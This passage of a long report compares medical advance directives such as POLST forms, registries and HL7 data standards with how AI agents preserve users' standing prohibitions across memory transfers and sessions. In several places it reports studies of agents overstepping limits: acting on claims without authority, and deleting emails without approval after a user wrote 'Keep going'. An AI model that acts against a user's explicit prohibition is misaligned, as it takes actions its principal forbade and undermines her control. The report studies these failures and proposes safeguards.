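Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often a prohibition survives either vendor's import. Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* lists earlier instructions among the things a user can transfer, but gives no success rate. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) notes that production systems already support importing and exporting memory, usually without a controlled measure of what is lost. A researcher could easily test this by giving one assistant fifty prohibitions, some saved and some only typed in chat, running the import, and then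 giving the new agent tasks that are likely to lead it to break them. Until someone does this, the compaction and handoff experiments are the best guide, and they suggest that two rewrites by models will lose or weaken a fair number of rules. A common format for directives might avoid the rewriting.

Users can face a similar transfer without changing vendors. When Anthropic moved people to its new memory system in 2026, it let them export their old memories until 9 September and paste back anything Claude seemed to have forgotten, but a user would have had to notice that a rule was missing before restoring it.

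### The same memory, read by different models

A rule copied word for word may still have a different effect when another model reads it. *Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) attributes this to ambiguity. In its example, "The deadline was moved, but only if the client signs off", a reader can't tell whether the client has signed off, and different models may assume different answers.

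To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote 176 invented memories to remove the ambiguity and gave both versions to three families of models. If ambiguity was causing the disagreement, the models should have agreed more on the rewritten versions. The rewrites made no significant difference to agreement on factual content. The models agreed slightly more about emotional tone, but that result disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The pilot was small enough to miss a modest effect, but it gives no real support to the idea that clearer wording would solve the problem.

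Earlier findings on sharing memories between models are mixed. Vadnere and Lonarkar cite a study called MemCollab, in which agents built on different models did worse when they shared memories. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* also cites an experiment in which small Qwen models answered questions roughly as well with memories written by GPT-4o as with memories written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither result is about obeying a rule.

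Zhan and colleagues have better evidence, because they gave seven models identical memories and tasks. When the memory described the claim's source in words, DeepSeek's V4-Pro acted without authority in 22.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 50.6%, partly because DeepSeek acted less often in general. When the memory had a correct authority label instead, six of the models acted without authority in at most 1.7% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini still did so in 33.1%, even though it completed authorised tasks about as often as the best of the others. A user could therefore move a correctly labelled memory unchanged to a new model, and the new model might act on claims that the old one had not acted on.

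## Directives that arrive but are misread or overridden

A signed order limiting treatment doesn't reliably keep a patient out of intensive care. In *Association of Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment with ICU Admission*, Lee, Brumback and colleagues (2020) examined the records of 1,818 people with a chronic illness and a POLST who died between 2010 and 2017. All had been in one of two hospitals in the same academic system during their last six months. The researchers compared the treatment level on each form with the care the patient received in their last hospital stay.

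A comfort-only order limits care to relieving symptoms. A limited-interventions order allows measures such as antibiotics and intravenous fluids, but not intensive care. Intensive care units admitted 31% of the 401 patients with comfort-only orders, 46% of the 761 with limited-interventions orders, and 62% of the 656 with full-treatment orders. After adjustment for other differences, comfort-only patients were about half as likely as full-treatment patients to go to intensive care, and limited-interventions patients about four-fifths as likely. So the orders probably had some effect, and the strictest probably had the most.

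Still, 38% of the patients with limiting orders received intensive care that may have conflicted with their form. A summary by the hospice provider VITAS, *POLST Documents Linked to Lower Rates of ICU Admission*, adds that 18% received at least one life-sustaining treatment (a ventilator, drugs to raise blood pressure, dialysis or CPR).

The study leaves out patients whose orders kept them out of hospital and patients who went to intensive care against their orders and recovered, so neither figure measures how often POLST forms fail in general.

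### Why discordant care may not be wrong

Lee said in UW Medicine's *Signed orders help patients avoid unwanted ICU care* that care conflicting with a POLST is "not always inappropriate", because patients and their families may change their minds. A POLST doesn't bind the patient, and either the patient or a surrogate can ask for more treatment at any time. In a different study, 44% of patients said they wanted something other than their recorded code status, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. But Lee also said that in many cases such a conflict "represents a failure of the POLST system".

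Some hospital teams may never have seen the form. Some patients may have gone to intensive care for monitoring or symptom relief, since more than half of the comfort-only patients who went there received none of the four life-sustaining treatments. The published figures don't show how often each explanation applies.

*POLST-Discordant Intensive Care Near the End of Life* (Lee, 2019), an earlier analysis probably of many of the same patients, found that the time between signing the form and entering hospital made no independent difference to whether patients received care that conflicted with it. This is weak evidence against gradual changes of mind as the main explanation, since patients with older forms should then have received conflicting care more often. It doesn't rule out sudden changes of mind, because a crisis can lead someone to reconsider even a form they signed last week.

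### How emergency staff misread forms

In two of the TRIAD surveys, led by emergency physician Ferdinando Mirarchi, 223 physicians and 1,069 ambulance and other prehospital staff read about critically ill patients, looked at their POLST forms and chose what to do. Respondents reached no consensus on most of the scenarios, according to Relias Media's *Study: Emergency providers often lack consensus* (2015). When a form ordered no resuscitation and comfort measures only, 10% of physicians and 15% of prehospital staff would still have attempted CPR.

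Mirarchi defined consensus as 95% agreement, so this scenario fell short even though 90% of the physicians agreed. The standard is demanding, but patients can't choose who responds to their emergency.

Staff also make the opposite mistake of withholding treatment that a directive allows. An order not to resuscitate applies when the heart or breathing has stopped, but Mirarchi says clinicians commonly take it to mean "do not treat". He recalls a 67-year-old man whose lawyer had told him his living will would matter only when doctors could do nothing more for him. When the man later had a heart attack, it almost went untreated because someone misunderstood the document.

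The American Association for Physician Leadership describes another of Mirarchi's surveys, about an otherwise healthy woman whose living will refused all potentially life-saving treatment. Only 43% of more than 700 physicians would have intervened to save her life. Mirarchi thinks they all should have, because she had no terminal condition and her living will therefore didn't apply.

When a directive is lost, care moves towards full treatment. Misreading one can also move care towards less treatment, which can harm people who would have been safer with no document.

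Some forms are hard for anyone to follow. In another scenario, 75% of the 223 emergency physicians would not have defibrillated a man whose form refused CPR but allowed defibrillation. A shock to restart the heart is normally part of CPR, so it is difficult to say those physicians were wrong.

### Blank sections and conflicting orders

*Decisions by Default* (Clemency, Cordes and colleagues, 2017) reports on 100 MOLST forms that came with patients to an emergency department in New York State. All 100 included a decision about CPR, but only 56 specified a general level of treatment and only 51 covered future hospital stays. Sixty-nine had at least one blank section. Because full treatment is the default, a patient who refuses CPR and skips the other questions may receive treatment they would have refused.

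The researchers also looked for contradictory orders. Fourteen forms had comfort-only orders, and of these, four also allowed hospital transfer, six a trial of intravenous fluids and six antibiotics. The abstract mistakenly gives 14 as the percentage of patients who asked for comfort measures only but also for hospital transfer, fluids or antibiotics.

These combinations may not be contradictory, since antibiotics can relieve the discomfort of an infection. Clemency and colleagues also counted "no limitations on medical interventions" as contradicting an order against resuscitation, though a patient can reasonably want every treatment while their heart is beating and no resuscitation once it stops. Breyre and colleagues used that combination as a valid form in their survey of California paramedics.

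Alvin Moss, a professor at West Virginia University, doubted that the New York forms were typical and checked two state registries. Relias Media's *More Than 90% of POLST Forms Correct and Complete* reports that 99.2% of 268,386 Oregon forms and 96.6% of 10,122 West Virginia forms had orders on both resuscitation and the general level of treatment. Only 0.11% of the Oregon forms and 2.53% of the West Virginia forms contained contradictions.

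Moss considered only those two sections, while the 69% from New York includes forms with a blank anywhere. But even by Moss's measure, only 56 of 100 New York forms were complete. Moss credits statewide education for the better results, which suggests that the problem of blank sections can be fixed.

### Reading an order correctly but not knowing what to do

Breyre and colleagues presented 118 paramedics with six fictional patients who had POLST forms and were not in cardiac arrest. On each form, at least 96% of the paramedics identified the treatment level correctly, but they agreed much less about what to do next.

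One patient was a woman with ovarian cancer in hospice care. She was short of breath and wanted relief without going to hospital, and her form specified comfort-focused treatment. Ten per cent of the paramedics would have taken her to hospital anyway, and 62% would have called a physician for guidance. Fifty-eight per cent chose to record her as staying home "against medical advice", although a physician had signed the order she was following.

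Another patient was a 101-year-old man who had fallen without injury and wanted to stay at home. Thirteen paramedics (11%) would have taken him to hospital. Only 40% of the participants had received formal training on the form, and 36% agreed afterwards that it was confusing. Crews on real calls might do better, because they can talk to the patient and family.

### Orders against going to hospital

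Nursing homes often send residents to hospital despite directives not to transfer them. Nemiroff, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to “No Transfer to Hospital” Advance Directives Among Nursing Home Residents*, reviewed the charts of 748 residents from ten homes in Nova Scotia. Almost three-quarters of the residents had gone to hospital, and 51.3% of those had an explicit directive against it. Most of the transfers against a directive followed injuries from falls.

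The 51.3% is the share of transferred residents who had such a directive, not the share of directives that staff ignored. But the directives didn't appear to reduce the number of transfers. ECRI's *“Do Not Hospitalize” Orders for Nursing Home Residents Associated With Lower Odds*, however, summarises a New York study of 43,024 residents, in which 3% of those with an order against hospitalisation had a hospital stay in the previous 90 days, compared with 7% of the others.

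Sending a resident to hospital doesn't always break a comfort-only order. *Comfort Measures Orders and Hospital Transfers* (Unroe, O'Kelly Phillips and colleagues, 2019) studied 177 Indiana nursing home residents who had these orders and went to hospital. Indiana's orders allow a transfer when staff can't keep the resident comfortable in the home, and about a third of the transfers studied followed falls, injuries or fractures. Project nurses judged 77% of the transfers unavoidable.

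But they also found that communication needed improvement in 59.5% of cases. One doctor reported having no access to the records at night and relying on the nurse to mention a comfort-only order. In another case, the nurse wanted to send the resident to hospital, the daughter seemed reluctant and confused, and the doctor on call knew nothing about the background.

Residents or their families requested 11% of the transfers, and relatives told the researchers they hoped the hospital could find out what was wrong. One resident made an exception to her order and agreed to go for tests, but she kept her other limits, telling her family, "I don't want anybody cutting on me."

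### Families and events that the order did not foresee

For *Obligated To Say “Yes”*, Stefanko, Trenga-Schein and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 emergency physicians, mostly in Oregon, about transfers to larger hospitals for patients who were unlikely to survive. Physicians complained that planning documents often didn't cover what had happened. One gave the example of a patient with dementia who trips and has bleeding in the head: "Does that mean that nothing should be done? I don't think so."

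The same study describes a woman with Parkinson's disease who had a POLST and choked. The man with her tried to clear her airway, attempted CPR and asked that everything possible be done to save her. The physician said, "We basically threw out the POLST form."

This decision is defensible because choking can be reversible and she may have signed the form with a slow decline in mind. But trouble swallowing is a common complication of Parkinson's disease, so she may have been thinking of this kind of death. A physician who decides that an order wasn't meant for the present emergency can easily be wrong.

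Several physicians said they would follow the family, and one cited fear of a lawsuit. The researchers invited 87 physicians and interviewed 16, so the study can explain why physicians override forms but not how often.

### The evidence that orders usually work

*How well do POLST forms assure that patients get the end-of-life care*, an evidence summary for clinicians, reports that 91% to 100% of patients who refuse CPR on a POLST die without attempted CPR. It also reports that 6% of patients with comfort-only orders die in hospital, compared with 34% of patients without a form.

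Zingmond, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship of POLST to Hospitalization and ICU Care Among Nursing Home Residents*, followed 1.1 million California nursing home residents between 2011 and 2016. After adjusting for health and for lasting differences between residents, they found that a signed order for comfort care and no CPR was associated with 56 fewer hospital days per 100 person-years than having no POLST, including 22 fewer in intensive care. Residents whose forms requested CPR and full treatment used hospitals about as much as those with no form, as one would expect if full treatment is the default.

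However, unsigned comfort-care forms were associated with almost as large a reduction, 51 hospital days. Ambulance crews may not honour an unsigned form, so part of the effect probably comes from staff and relatives knowing what the resident wants. The signature made more difference for the less restrictive option of selective treatment without CPR, where signed forms were associated with 47 fewer hospital days and unsigned forms with 30 fewer.

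*The influence of POLST on treatment intensity at the end of life* (Vranas, Plinke and Bourne, 2021) reviewed 20 studies covering 104,554 patients. *Improving Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST) Documentation* (Moshiri, Guitron and Mun, 2026) summarises that review's result as moderate-strength evidence that orders to limit treatment may reduce it near the end of life. *An Integrative Review of the State of POLST Science* found that, in 14 of 18 analyses, POLST use was significantly associated with care that matched the documentation. These studies didn't assign forms at random, and people who sign an order to limit treatment may also have doctors and relatives who would limit it anyway.

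This evidence is compatible with the 38% that Lee and colleagues found. An order against CPR has an obvious trigger and requires one response, while an order for comfort care leaves someone to judge whether a broken hip needs a hospital. Their figures also suggest that orders work best in the kind of crisis the patient had in mind:

| Patients | Discordant care, comfort-only orders | Discordant care, limited-interventions orders |
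| --- | --- | --- |
| With cancer | 23% | 31% |
| Without cancer | 36% | 49% |
| Admitted for an injury | 45% | 56% |
| Admitted for another reason | 27% | 39% |

A cancer patient who signs a form is probably thinking about dying of cancer, and few people expect a car crash or a bad fall. Cancer patients may also talk with their doctors more about dying, which could explain part of the difference.

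### What an agent should do when a rule meets an unforeseen case

Ms. Nair's rule could also apply in a situation she hadn't considered. Suppose a tenant emails at two in the morning because water is coming through the ceiling. The agent can find her emergency plumber's number in an old message. Her rule clearly covers a reply to the tenant, but she probably wasn't thinking about floods when she typed "never send anything until I approve it".

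The agent could follow her instruction literally and leave a draft for the morning. It could infer that the rule was meant to prevent embarrassing or costly emails, and send the number. Or it could wake her with a notification and ask.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that she would approve the email, *L* the loss from sending an email she would have stopped, *D* the loss from holding back one she wanted sent, and *c* the cost of asking. The expected costs are:

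- sending without approval: (1 − *p*) × *L*
- waiting: *p* × *D*
- asking: *c*

For a routine rent reminder, *p* might be 0.9, *L* 100, *D* 5 and *c* 1. The expected loss is 10 from sending, 4.5 from waiting and 1 from asking, so the agent should ask. If she is on a flight and can't answer, it should wait, even though she would probably approve. In a flood, *D* might be 500, which makes the expected loss from waiting large enough to easily justify waking her.

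But if *p* rises to 0.99 for the reminder, the expected loss is 1 for sending and 4.95 for waiting, so sending comes out ahead. The agent estimates *p* itself, and Ms. Nair gave her rule because she didn't want to rely on the agent's judgement about what she would approve. When a prohibition clearly covers an action, the agent should normally choose only between waiting and asking.

Inferring a directive's purpose is more useful when the wording leaves a gap, and it is safer to extend a prohibition this way than to narrow it. For example, an agent may be unsure whether "send" covers a calendar invitation. An invitation reaches the tenant just as an email does, so the agent should hold it for approval too. If the agent has misunderstood her, the mistake causes a short delay.

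Danger to life is the hardest case for this approach. If a tenant reported a smell of gas and Ms. Nair didn't answer, she would almost certainly want the agent to tell the tenant to leave and call the emergency line. It would be better for the agent to ask, when she first gives the rule, whether it covers emergencies. Indiana's comfort-only orders similarly state when a transfer to hospital is acceptable.

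### Ranking a stored directive against a new request

Sometimes the user says something new that seems to conflict with the old rule. In medicine, a patient who can still decide can override the form, and a surrogate usually can too. Turnbull and colleagues argued that the form matters most when neither can speak up.

Alibaba has published a ranking for a prototype voice agent in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026). When instructions conflict, the agent follows them in this order:

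1. core rules
2. the user's current explicit request
3. the user's stored preferences
4. the assistant's profile, which includes its persona

Long-term memory supplies facts but is not part of the ranking, and what the user says now replaces an older memory. Alibaba says it wants to prevent a persona or remembered text from overriding rules on tools, permissions and safety. The published evaluation measured how well the prototype divided work between a fast voice model and a slower background agent, so it doesn't show whether the agent follows this ranking.

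The ranking makes sense for most preferences. If Ms. Nair has asked for short emails and now requests a detailed one, she should get it. Her approval rule is harder to rank. If it were treated as a stored preference, any conflicting current request would override it, so a model that mistakenly infers a conflict could set the rule aside.

The agent can follow both her rule and the instruction "Email Mr. Ortiz that the plumber is coming on Thursday" by writing the email, showing it to her and sending it once she approves. If she says "Send it now, I don't need to see it," the agent should obey, because she has explicitly made an exception. The rule should still apply to the next email. The Indiana resident who accepted tests but not surgery made a similar distinction.

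A rule that blocks irreversible actions is safer among the core rules, preferably as a permission setting. Ms. Nair could still change it, but only deliberately. Only the user's own current requests should rank second. A tenant who writes "please just confirm by return" has made a current request, but has no authority to release the agent from Ms. Nair's rule.

### Why silence or "continue" should not withdraw a directive

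In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent sometimes deleted emails without approval after messages such as "Keep going". That was an instruction to continue the task, which was to suggest deletions. A user could say it just as naturally whether or not she still wanted to approve each deletion, so it is no evidence that she has withdrawn the rule.

Silence is even weaker evidence that a user has withdrawn a directive. People give standing directives so that they don't have to repeat them, and a user who trusts the agent to remember one won't mention it again. If silence cancelled the directive, she would lose its protection because she relied on it. Code status orders that lapse at discharge cause the same problem.

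The costs also favour keeping the rule, since an unnecessary question does less harm than an unwanted email.

Users forget to cancel rules they no longer need, and an agent that never drops any can become tiresome. If Ms. Nair has approved forty rent reminders in a row without changing a word, she may well be happy for the agent to send them without showing her first. Her approvals are a good reason for the agent to suggest that change and wait for her answer, but each covered only one email, so they don't authorize the agent to make the change itself.

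Alibaba's prototype applies a similar principle to tasks. Talking over the assistant stops its speech, but cancelling a background task requires an explicit request and confirmation from the agent doing the work. This protects users from losing a task by accident, but it could be dangerous for someone trying, as Summer Yue was, to stop an agent in the middle of its deletions. An agent should pause on any plausible request to stop, and require explicit words only before doing something the user has forbidden.

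## Forms, registries and machine-readable formats

A living will is mostly prose, which a doctor has to interpret for the patient in front of her. With a POLST form, the clinician and patient do that interpreting in advance, when there is time to ask questions, and record the result mostly by ticking boxes, so that a paramedic can act on it within seconds.

### What the POLST form changed

Sections A and B of the form cover the decisions that come up most often in an emergency. Zive, Jimenez and colleagues (2019), in *Changes Over Time in the Oregon Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment Registry*, compared the last forms of Oregon patients who died of natural causes in two periods. The table shows the options and how many patients chose each.

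| Section | Choice | Deaths in 2010–11 | Deaths in 2015–16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: resuscitation | Attempt CPR | 7.5% | 12.8% |
| A: resuscitation | Do not attempt CPR | 92.5% | 87.1% |
| B: medical interventions | Full treatment | 6.4% | 11.3% |
| B: medical interventions | Limited treatment | 26.7% | 36.5% |
| B: medical interventions | Comfort measures only | 66.1% | 51.6% |
| B: medical interventions | Left blank | 0.7% | 0.6% |

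Other parts of the form cover tube feeding, additional orders and signatures. A paramedic needs section A if the patient's heart and breathing have stopped, and section B if they haven't. Oregon put the whole form on one bright pink sheet, so crews know what to look for on a fridge door or in a folder of papers.

Fixed choices prevent vague phrases like "no heroic measures". They also make missing answers easy to see, but people still leave sections blank, as they did on the New York forms.

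The drawback is that the form's options only approximate what the patient wants. Mr. Hale refused only a breathing tube. He would probably tick "limited treatment", which rules out the tube but generally also rules out intensive care, which he never refused. His clinician could write something more exact under additional orders, but then the paramedic would have to read sentences again.

The form also leaves out the patient's reasons. If Mr. Hale fears spending months on a ventilator, he might still accept a tube for an hour while a doctor clears a blocked airway, but he wouldn't if he wants no machines at all. The boxes look the same in both cases. HL7's *PACIO Advance Healthcare Directive Interoperability Implementation Guide*, a draft standard for exchanging these documents electronically, now has an entry for the rationale behind the orders.

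### State versions and the national form

Each state has its own version of the form. ONC's *United States Core Data for Interoperability* (2026), the federal list of data that health record systems should be able to exchange, warns that the names and requirements of portable orders vary by jurisdiction. New York's MOLST has separate questions about future hospital stays, intravenous fluids and antibiotics, while Oregon's form puts most such decisions in section B. Signature rules also differ, and a form that is complete in one state may lack something another requires.

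National POLST released a national form in 2019 to give states a common layout and wording. An ambulance crew near a state border could then recognise a neighbouring state's form, and researchers and software developers could work with one set of choices. But states can keep their own versions, and a common layout doesn't change state law on who may sign a form or whether crews must honour one from another state.

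### Oregon's registry

Oregon set up a statewide registry that keeps a copy of each form so that crews can look up a patient's orders when the paper is missing. Since December 2009, state law has required health professionals to submit completed forms unless the patient opts out.

Crews originally queried the registry by phoning a 24-hour centre at Oregon Health & Science University, where staff looked up the patient and read out the orders. A crew with Mr. Hale could have done this without finding any paper in his room, as long as they knew his name and thought to call.

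The registry received 39,875 forms in 2010 and 56,950 in 2016. Zive and colleagues reported more than 350,000 forms for over 220,000 patients, so many patients had more than one, and the registry has to give out the right one. The share of people dying of natural causes who had a registered form rose from 30.9% in 2010–11 to 45.3% in 2015–16. Some of that rise probably comes from clinicians submitting more forms rather than more patients completing them, because POLST had already been widely used in Oregon for years.

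Some patients with a form are still missing from the registry. Some organisations don't submit forms consistently, and registry staff can't enter a form if they can't read the patient's details, the signature or the date. Zive and colleagues write that a large number of forms are illegible in this way. Some hospices tell patients to call the hospice instead of an ambulance, and don't routinely submit the patients' forms. If a patient's relatives call an ambulance anyway, the crew may get an older form from the registry.

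Forms are also getting older before anyone uses them. The median time between a patient's last form and death rose from 5 weeks in the first period to 21 weeks in the second, and from 9 to 52 weeks for patients with dementia. This is partly because the registry was new in the first period and held few old forms.

Zive and colleagues worry most about old forms that request CPR and full treatment. In earlier studies, most patients who completed more than one form moved towards less treatment as death approached, so a request for full treatment may be out of date a year later. Such a form adds little when it is new, since a crew would attempt CPR without it, and it can mislead the crew later. Stored permissions could cause the same problem for an agent that acts unless told not to. A note that Ms. Nair is happy for rent reminders to go out changes little on the day she says it, but a year later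 the agent could rely on it to send an email she would now want to see first.

### England's palliative care records

England tried to share much more information. *Crash course in EPaCCS (Electronic Palliative Care Coordination Systems)* (Petrova, Riley and colleagues, 2016) describes local systems that grew out of a 2008 national strategy. Each gives family doctors, ambulance services, hospitals, hospices and care homes a shared record of a patient who is probably in the last year of life. The record covers the patient's condition, medication, carers and wishes, and the national standard for these records has 51 items. Most of the recorded wishes aren't legally binding, unlike the orders in an American POLST registry.

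In the south-west of England, a reported 8.3% of patients without cancer who were on the system died in hospital, compared with 49.4% of those who weren't on it. Coordinate My Care, the London system, reported that 77.8% of its patients died in a place they had chosen.

Neither figure is good evidence that the systems caused the difference. Doctors may have registered the patients who had already made plans to die at home. The London percentage also covers only 7,614 of the 12,362 patients who died, those whose preferred and actual places of death were both recorded. If none of the others died where they wanted to, the figure would be about 48%. A national evaluation compared areas with and without these systems and found no statistically significant difference in deaths at the patient's usual residence, hospital admissions or use of resources.

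Low coverage may explain part of this. By late 2014, 43% of England's local health commissioning groups reported having a working system. Even Coordinate My Care, the largest, included only 16.6% of the people in its area who were thought to be near the end of life. An effect on a sixth of patients would be hard to see in figures for a whole area.

Petrova and colleagues give several reasons for the slow progress, and most of them have little to do with the content of the record:

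- Coordinate My Care had to involve more than 4,600 separate settings and teams, many of them free to decline.
- Clinicians who used a web-based system needed a separate log-in and had to enter the same information twice. Building the system into the area's most common record software avoided this, but put everyone with different software at a disadvantage.
- The main documents on data-sharing rules ran to 629 pages and still didn't answer many of the developers' questions.
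- The systems had acquired a reputation as "death registers".

An ambulance service that covers a wide area may also have to deal with several of these systems. Scotland instead built one central system that took its data from family doctors' records twice a day, so nobody had to retype it. In Lothian, the share of specialist palliative care patients whose information was available to out-of-hours services rose from 49% in 2008 to 75% in 2012, then fell to 71% in 2013.

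These English figures are about a decade old, but interviews by Campling and colleagues suggest that access was still a problem in 2026. Crews in one area couldn't open the forms their own service stored.

Most electronic systems aren't designed to share directives this widely. Sarıca Çevik, Muente and colleagues (2024), in *Systems for electronic documentation and sharing of advance care planning preferences*, reviewed 34 reports from four countries. In 23 of them, the system was part of a single electronic health record. Ten reports described access for providers in several care settings, and only two described access for emergency care before the patient reaches hospital.

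### Scanned documents and structured data

A hospital can store a POLST form as a scan or as structured data. A scan keeps the exact wording, the signature and any notes in the margin, but someone has to open it and read it. Structured data puts each choice in its own field, usually with a standard code, so software can show "no CPR" at the top of the record or warn a doctor who orders something the patient has refused. A hospital can also label the scan with the document type and date, which makes it easier to find, but software still can't use the patient's choices.

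Portable orders are usually scanned, according to a draft of HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*. A person has to check the scans. *Using the Electronic Health Record Patient Portal to Collect Advance Directives* (Chirra, Manteuffel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the University of California, Los Angeles lets patients upload their own documents. Trained records staff check each one, file it in the right place and enter the surrogate's name in a separate field. They accept a POLST only if section A has an answer and both the clinician and the patient (or surrogate) have signed and dated the form.

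Patients uploaded 7,274 documents in 41 months, and staff rejected 2,574 of them (35%). Some lacked signatures, dates or witnesses, and others were the wrong kind of document, such as a financial power of attorney. Only 397 of the rejected documents came back corrected within the same calendar month.

Checking documents keeps invalid ones from passing as valid. But an undated directive may still describe what the patient wants, and even unsigned forms seemed to influence care in the study by Zingmond and colleagues. A hospital might do better to keep an incomplete document, clearly labeled, than to leave it out of the record.

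### The American data standards in 2026

Structured data helps only if the receiving system can read it. HL7 is an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data, and its FHIR standard gives software a common structure for things like patients, documents and orders. A FHIR implementation guide sets out how to use that structure for one purpose. This is how the main American standards stood in late 2026:

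| Standard | Status | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HL7 advance directive guide, version 1 | Official version since January 2024 | Documents that patients write, such as living wills |
| HL7 advance directive guide, version 2 | Working draft | Adds POLST and similar orders |
| US Core, version 9 | Published | Hospital orders based on a portable order |
| Federal core data list, version 6 | Developers could upgrade certified products to it from 29 August 2026 | Added portable medical orders |
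| Federal core data list, version 7 | Published in July 2026 | Added the patient's healthcare agent |

The official guide, HL7's *PACIO Advance Directive Interoperability Implementation Guide* (2024), leaves out portable medical orders, the form that ambulance crews can act on. The federal list included these orders sooner. AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025), a newsletter for health informatics specialists, reported their addition in July 2025. In a bulletin a year later, ONC (2026) explained that it had also added the healthcare agent, its term for a surrogate, so that staff could identify that person quickly in an emergency.

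The federal list includes advance directives, portable orders and healthcare agents, but a patient's choices may still not reach the next hospital in a usable form. ONC requires a standard vocabulary for many items, including drug allergies, but lists none for these three. One of its examples of advance directive information is an indication that a living will is on file. A system could therefore exchange that item correctly without telling the receiving doctor what the patient refused.

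HL7's guides supply the missing codes. Under one of them, US Core, a clinician reviews the patient's portable form and enters a hospital order based on it. The order links to the form, which may be a scan. In a published example, HL7 gives the order the code "No CPR: Do Not Attempt Resuscitation" and links it to the patient's POLST.

HL7 reports that those involved disagreed about whether the separate order was a good idea. Supporters argued that staff need something they can act on, and that the order would show that the form had followed the patient. Critics pointed out that a coded order may reflect only part of the form. Both are right, which is a good reason to keep the order linked to the form. The new order also names a new "requester", who, according to HL7's *StructureDefinition ADI PMOServiceRequest*, a technical page of the advance directive guide, is the clinician who enters the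 order locally, not the one who wrote the original.

Structured data can also be wrong in ways that a ticked box rarely is. FHIR orders have an optional "doNotPerform" field, which reverses the meaning of the order when set to "true". An example order that HL7 published with the draft of version 2 has the code "Yes CPR" and "doNotPerform: true", which taken literally is an order not to give CPR. But in the story HL7 wrote to accompany the examples, the invented patient, Betsy Smith-Johnson, wants CPR and full treatment. A nurse who saw only the code would resuscitate her, while software that applied both fields would display an order not to. The example in US Core avoids this problem by putting the prohibition in the code itself.

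HL7's guide also doesn't yet cover rules like Ms. Nair's. Besides documents written by patients and orders written by clinicians, HL7 recognises a third category for "prohibitions and obligations" that a patient states during one episode of care and that apply only to that episode. This is the closest medical equivalent of a rule that a user types at the start of a session. HL7 deferred the category to a future version in 2024, and has done so again in the working draft of version 2.

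### Instruction files for agents

AGENTS.md is a plain text file in a software project's folder, with instructions for how coding agents should work on the project. Many vendors' agents look for a file with that name, much as Claude Code looks for its own instruction file. Like the POLST form, AGENTS.md has the advantage of being a recognisable document in a predictable place.

In format, AGENTS.md is closer to a living will than to a POLST, because it has no fixed choices or required fields and its writer can use any headings. A file could contain "Never delete the customer database", "Use British spelling" and "The tests take ten minutes", and the agent would receive all three as the same kind of text. The writer can express almost anything, including exceptions and reasons, but the software can't pick out the prohibition and enforce it.

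The file also belongs to a project rather than a person, so anyone who can edit the project's files can usually remove a rule, and a user who moves to another project has to write the rule again. People who use agents for things other than coding have even fewer tools. The Next Web's *LLMs remember your code, not your life* describes a rich set of tools for keeping coding agents informed and almost nothing comparable for a user's health or finances.

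### Two proposals for portable memory

In *Memory Belongs to the User* (July 2026), Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, researchers at the software company MacPaw, propose Portable Memory, a common file format for what AI products remember about a user. A user would export a folder of plain text files from one product and import it into another.

The format has 15 standard types of record. The ten that the paper names include dated events, facts, procedures and "core profile blocks", which an agent receives in every session. None of the ten is for directives or prohibitions. Ms. Nair's rule would do best as a core profile block, because the agent would then get it without having to search. If the exporting product saved it as a fact instead, the agent would have to find it among thousands of others. In one of the paper's sample records, a note about who leads a laboratory has a confidence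 score of 0.7. Such a score makes sense for a fact, but not for an instruction like "never send anything", which is neither true nor false.

A vendor could add its own record type for directives. Products that don't recognise the type would still have to keep the records byte for byte and pass them on at the next export. This would prevent the losses that occur when a model rewrites the user's rules, but the new product could still carry a rule without ever showing it to its agent, just as a scanned POLST can be on file without anyone opening it.

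Portable Memory handles withdrawn directives better than most memory systems. When a user deletes something, the format keeps a record of the deletion, and the importing product must apply deletions before it adds anything. An old backup therefore can't bring back a rule the user has cancelled.

Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues call adoption of their proposed format "unproven" and acknowledge that both working versions of the software, and the one product that uses the format, come from MacPaw. They also mention two similar formats that other people have proposed. If vendors choose different ones, users could face the same problem as patients whose forms change at the state border.

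Researchers at Stanford are working on a live connection instead of a file. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes a server between AI assistants and whatever software stores the user's preferences. Through the server, an assistant can see how the preferences are organised, search them and update them. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users state their preferences in ordinary language, decide which assistants may see which ones, and withdraw access later.

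Withdrawing an agent's access to someone's preferences doesn't limit what the agent may do, though. If Ms. Nair stopped an assistant from reading her preferences, it would lose her rule about approval along with the rest, but it might still be able to send email.

A prohibition in this system is one preference among many, and the assistant has to search for it. Li and colleagues' experiment showed that this kind of search can fail badly for rules about conduct. The privacy protections could make the problem worse. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on the protocol, recommends giving each application only the information it needs for its task. For a message to Mr. Ortiz about a plumber, that might be his address and the plumber's number. The component that selects the information would have to identify a rule about all messages as relevant to this one.

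The same report does propose separate categories for preferences, goals, constraints, relationships and facts, each with a source and a period of validity. It also requires that what the user stated be kept separate from what a model inferred. Ms. Nair's rule, "never send anything", would fit naturally under constraints, but the constraints in the report's example are that a pupil can study for 25 to 30 minutes on weekdays and an hour at weekends. These are circumstances to plan around, and an agent that treated Ms. Nair's rule the same way might send an email when the schedule was tight.

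| Format | Where Ms. Nair's rule would go | Field for prohibitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGENTS.md | A sentence among other instructions | None |
| Portable Memory | A core profile block or a fact | None among the types named, but a vendor could add one |
| Human Context Protocol | A stored preference | None described, but developers could define one |
| Stanford workshop's proposed categories | A constraint | Shared with other kinds of limits |

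### A minimal record for a user's directive

A better record would keep the user's exact words, as a scan does, next to fields that software can act on, as a coded order does. Eight fields are probably enough. Here they are for Ms. Nair, assuming the agent asked her about emergencies when she gave the rule.

| Field | Ms. Nair's rule |
| --- | --- |
| Exact words | "Never send anything until I approve it" |
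| Scope | Everything sent from her accounts, in every session and by every subagent |
| Forbidden action | Sending an email, text message or calendar invitation that she hasn't approved |
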